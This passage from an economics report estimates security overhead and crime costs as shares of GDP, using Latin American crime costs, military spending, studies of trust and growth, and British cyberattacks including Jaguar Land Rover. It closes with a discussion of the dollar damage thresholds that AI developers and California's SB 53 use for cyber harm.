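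| Cost of crime in Latin America, earlier study | Share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Government spending | 1.51% |
| Private security spending | 1.37% |
| Remainder, including murder victims' and prisoners' lost income | about 0.7% |

Protection and punishment therefore cost Latin America about 2.9% of GDP. This covers violent crime as well as theft, so the fairest comparison is with the Dutch security account, which also covers both and came to 1.9% of national product in 2024. By that measure, Latin America's share is about one and a half times the Dutch share.

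The IDB's *Crime exacts steep social, public and private costs* reports that the earlier study put the cost of crime at 2.75% of GDP in the United States, and that the average for developed countries was about half the Latin American figure. The United States is richer than most of those countries, so an extra cost of one percentage point of GDP has not been enough to keep it from prospering.

Crime in Latin America has slowed growth as well as imposing direct costs. The University of Navarra's *El coste económico de la violencia* reports an International Monetary Fund estimate that the region would grow half a percentage point faster each year if its murder rate fell to the world average. That estimate is of the effect of violence, so it doesn't show that spending on police and guards slows growth. The violence may do more harm than the spending.

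Countries have also spent heavily on their armed forces without becoming unstable. World military spending is roughly 2.5% of GDP. Britain spent about 4% in the last decade of the Cold War, according to *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2022) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the country's official fiscal forecaster. Wallis and North put US spending on defence, foreign affairs and veterans at 9.1% of national product in 1970. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2025) notes that NATO's leaders agreed in June 2025 to raise their target to 5% by 2035, including 1.5% for "resilience and security".

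The comparison with armies is imperfect because taxes spread the cost of an army across the economy, while a security check adds a cost to a single payment or sale. An overhead of 4% might be bearable if everyone paid a little, but could ruin the activities where it was concentrated.

### When people leave

People keep using a channel such as online shopping as long as:

**benefit over the next best option > expected loss + cost of the checks**

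Suppose a customer gains $4, before counting fraud and security checks, by placing a $50 order online instead of going to a shop. One order in 500 costs her $500 through fraud, so she expects to lose $1 per order. The security checks take three minutes, which she values at $1. She is still $2 better off. If both the fraud and the checks double, she gains nothing by ordering online.

Online retail sales equal about 5% of world GDP. If every order were like hers, the cost of the checks would have risen from 0.1% to 0.2% of GDP by the time shoppers began to leave. Once they left, the overhead would fall because nobody would be checking the orders. The contest model also predicts that overhead falls when defenders give up, and the two declines would look the same in the statistics.

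Britain's market for terrorism insurance broke down even though the average cost of attacks was small. After the Irish Republican Army (IRA) bombed London's Baltic Exchange in 1992, many insurers stopped covering commercial buildings against terrorism because they couldn't predict how many attacks would come or how bad they would be. The government set up a joint fund, Pool Re, in 1993 and promised to cover any losses the fund couldn't pay. By the time of the Office for Budget Responsibility's 2022 report, Pool Re had paid out a little over £1.25 billion for 17 attacks and had never used the government's guarantee.

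Cyber insurance has similar problems, because one flaw can affect thousands of policyholders at once. British cyber insurance prices rose by 102% in early 2022, according to an index compiled by the broker Marsh. Insurers kept selling it, though, and 43% of British businesses said they had some cover. The number of insurers still offering cover and the number of people still shopping online would probably be better warning signs of this kind of destabilisation than security's share of GDP.

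### What research on trust can show

*Trust and Growth* (Zak and Knack, 2001) comes close to a theory of security overhead. In its model, people save through brokers who may cheat them, and each saver divides her time between working and checking on her broker. She keeps checking until another hour of it would save her no more than an hour's wage. Zak and Knack define trust as the share of time people spend working instead of checking.

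Low trust reduces output directly, because people work less. It also reduces investment, because savers expect to lose some of their money to cheating. If trust falls far enough, people save too little for the economy to grow, and the country stays poor. Zak and Knack don't put a number on this threshold, at which checking and cheating destabilise an economy. They say it depends on how different people are from one another and on how well laws and customs punish cheats.

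They tested the theory on 41 market economies, using surveys that asked whether "most people can be trusted". The share who agreed ranged from 5.5% in Peru to 61.2% in Norway. Between 1970 and 1992, countries where this share was 15 percentage points higher grew nearly one percentage point a year faster than countries with similar incomes, schooling and prices for investment goods.

That difference is too big for time spent checking to explain alone. An extra percentage point of growth each year for 22 years makes a country about 24% richer, which is many times any plausible estimate of security overhead. Higher investment explains some of it, but the link between trust and growth shrinks by less than a third when Zak and Knack allow for investment. Beugelsdijk's *A note on the theory and measurement of trust* suggests that people may also say they trust others because courts and government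 offices work well, and that these institutions could be what makes the economy grow.

Growth could also make people more trusting. About half of the surveys took place midway through the period and the rest later. To deal with this, Zak and Knack predicted each country's trust partly from its shares of Catholics, Muslims and Orthodox Christians, and found that the predicted trust had almost the same link with growth. This result shows causation only if religion affects growth solely through trust, which is hard to believe.

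Later studies have had mixed results. *Trust and economic growth* (Beugelsdijk, de Groot and Schaik, 2004) found that Zak and Knack's result survived many changes to the method. *Trust and Growth* (Roth, 2024) describes a less favourable test by Berggren and colleagues, who studied 63 countries in the 1990s and found an effect about half as large. Once they removed outliers, especially China, the effect was statistically significant in only 10% of their 1,140 calculations.

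Roth followed 75 economies from 1980 to 2019 and compared each country with itself over time. He found that growth was highest when 44.4% of people said they trusted others. By his figures, a fall in trust from 40% to 30% goes with roughly 0.3 percentage points less growth a year, and a fall from 20% to 10% with about 0.8 points less. If AI scams make people less trusting, countries where trust is already low could lose the most growth.

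Roth's method is better than a comparison between countries for studying cause, but he had to estimate trust in years that had no survey. Something else can also make trust and growth fall together. In Greece, trust fell from 49.6% in 1985 to 9.9% in 2015, a period that ended in a severe debt crisis.

These researchers compared growth with survey answers, not with spending on protection. Their results support the idea that widespread cheating can slow growth, but we can't use them to estimate how much growth a country loses when overhead rises by 1% of GDP.

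### How long a large rise would take

If spending on protection and GDP each grow at a steady rate, the time a share takes to rise is:

**years = ln(final share ÷ starting share) ÷ ln((1 + growth of spending) ÷ (1 + growth of GDP))**

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose online protection starts at 0.5% of GDP, which is within today's estimated range, and GDP grows by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation. The share would have to rise eightfold to reach 4%, about what Britain spent on defence late in the Cold War.

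| Yearly growth in spending | Years to rise from 0.5% to 4% of GDP |
|---|---|
| 5% | Never |
| 9.9%, Gartner's forecast for 2030 | 46 |
| 12.7% | 29 |
| 25% | 12 |
| 50% | 6 |

The 12.7% rate is between BCG's estimate of recent budget growth and Gartner's forecast for 2026, the faster of the current estimates. Even at that rate, governments and companies would have decades to notice the rise and respond. If AI also raised GDP growth to 10% a year, the same rise would take about 86 years.

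Growth of 50% a year would take worldwide spending from $600 billion to more than $6 trillion in six years, and companies would struggle to hire and train enough people. The time users spend on security could grow faster, because a bank can add a security step for millions of customers in a day. But for working time alone to raise the middle estimate of online protection from 0.65% to 4% of GDP, everyone who works at a computer would have to spend more than an hour extra a day on security steps.

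A share of 4% within a few years is therefore unlikely. Spending could still jump after a disaster, which these steady growth rates don't allow for.

### One attack instead of a steady cost

A cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks from 1 September 2025. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British non-profit that rates such incidents, estimated the cost to Britain at £1.9 billion, more than any earlier cyberattack on the country (MCAC, *Jaguar Land Rover hack is costliest cyber attack in UK history*, 2025). Its range was £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion (Wells, 2025). The attack harmed more than 5,000 other organisations, because many suppliers depended on the company (Computer Weekly, *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*). The centre rated the attack three on a scale of five, a level that covers losses of £1 billion to £5 billion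 (NFDA, *Cyber attack on JLR triggers £1.9bn economic impact*, 2025).

The attack cost £1.9 billion, less than 0.07% of the UK's annual GDP of about £2.9 trillion. If all of that were output lost in a single quarter, it would be about 0.26% of that quarter's GDP, as much as the economy grows in some quarters. The real effect on GDP was probably smaller, because some of the cost was repairs and a carmaker can make up some lost production later.

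Lost production is an indirect cost, so most of the £1.9 billion isn't security overhead. If Britain spends the estimated world average of 0.65% of GDP on online protection, about ten attacks of this size a year would cost as much as that protection.

The OBR's 2022 report uses a scenario of a much worse attack, from the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, in which malicious software disables 95 electricity substations in and around London and south-east England. Rolling blackouts last three weeks and affect up to 11.3 million customers a day. GDP falls by just over 3% at the worst point and by 1.6% over the financial year. Government borrowing rises by £29 billion, of which £16 billion is emergency support and the rest comes from the weaker economy.

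| Event | Estimated cost | Share of national GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on the retailer Marks & Spencer, 2025 | £300 million | 0.01% |
| Attack on Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | £1.9 billion | 0.06% |
| One-day outage of US payment systems (scenario) | Up to $122 billion | 0.5% |
| Three weeks of blackouts in south-east England (scenario) | About £47 billion at today's GDP | 1.6% |

The OBR thought the blackout scenario unlikely. Attackers needed an estimated 19 to 31 months to prepare the attacks on Ukraine's grid in 2015 and 2016, and the defenders dealt with them quickly. The 2015 attack cut power to about 230,000 customers for up to six hours. AI would make the scenario more likely if it shortened the preparation or let criminals carry out attacks that now take a government's resources.

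In work for DSIT, KPMG modelled an attack on Britain's rail network. The cost would depend partly on how many passengers could drive or work from home, whereas few businesses can replace their electricity supply for three weeks.

If the blackout had a 1% chance of happening each year, the average loss would be 0.016% of GDP a year, or about £470 million. People will usually pay more than the average loss to avoid a disaster, but even ten times as much would be only 0.16% of GDP. Protecting the grid is therefore worth a lot of money, but it wouldn't require a large rise in the national overhead.

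Higher overheads after an attack could cost more than the attack itself. The scenario in the OBR's *Overview of the July 2022 Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2022) leaves "no lasting scars" because it assumes that the economy recovers within a year. The full report acknowledges that businesses might face higher overheads afterwards, for example because they update their computers more often, but the OBR left these costs out because they were too uncertain. At 0.2% of GDP a year, they would add up to the scenario's first-year loss after eight years.

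### The damage thresholds that AI developers use

The damage thresholds at which some AI developers have promised to add safeguards are dollar amounts, so the rise in cybercrime needed to reach one depends on what cybercrime costs now. The 20% rise that would reach $100 billion assumes a cost of $500 billion a year. The required rise is very different at either end of the 90% range from Lukosiute and colleagues:

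| Extra damage | If cybercrime costs $100 billion | If it costs $500 billion | If it costs $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| $10 billion | 10% | 2% | 1% |
| $100 billion | 100% | 20% | 10% |

None of these amounts would destabilise the world economy. An extra $100 billion is about 0.08% of world GDP, and more than half of it would be stolen money if the extra crime resembled today's. The thresholds limit the harm a developer may contribute to, and that harm can be unacceptable even when it is far too small to threaten a whole economy.

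California's AI safety law, SB 53, applies its $1 billion threshold to damage from a single incident. A 0.2% rise in ordinary cybercrime would be spread across many thousands of thefts, so it wouldn't meet the law's definition. The attack on Jaguar Land Rover did about $2.5 billion of damage, which is above the threshold, but the law also requires an AI model to have played a particular part in the incident.

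### Whether many small harms should count like one large event

Small crimes do most of the damage. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that cybercrime costs at least ten times as much each year as any single incident, even on cautious estimates. Their example is WannaCry, a 2017 attack that locked computers around the world and cost at most about $10 billion. A developer that considered only single events could therefore ignore most of the harm its model did. Small thefts can also cause more hardship than one large loss of the same total. If scammers take $2,000 from each of 500,000 households, some will miss their rent, while a large company can spread a $1 billion loss among its shareholders.

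A $1 billion theft mostly transfers wealth, while a factory shutdown that costs $1 billion mostly reduces output. A large attack also hits many firms at once. Repair firms run out of staff, suppliers run out of cash, and insurers can't use one customer's premiums to pay for another's losses if both claim in the same week.

Nobody could observe a 0.2% rise in cybercrime, so a rule about small harms would have to rely on forecasts, such as tests of how much a model helps a scammer. The rule would also need a higher threshold, because a popular email service or payment app could easily add $1 billion a year to worldwide fraud.

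Developers could set separate limits for harm from a single incident and harm spread over many, such as $1 billion for the first and $100 billion a year for the second. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI may already require them to consider both kinds of harm, because it requires them to assess the risk of "enabling large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". Lukosiute and colleagues think this could include many smaller attacks.

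A yearly limit on damage would also need a rule about whether to subtract AI's benefits. A model that added $120 billion of fraud and prevented $150 billion would exceed a $100 billion limit even though total losses had fallen. Subtracting the benefits would be reasonable if the same people gained and lost, but the savings might go mostly to large banks while the extra fraud fell on people whose banks had weaker protection.
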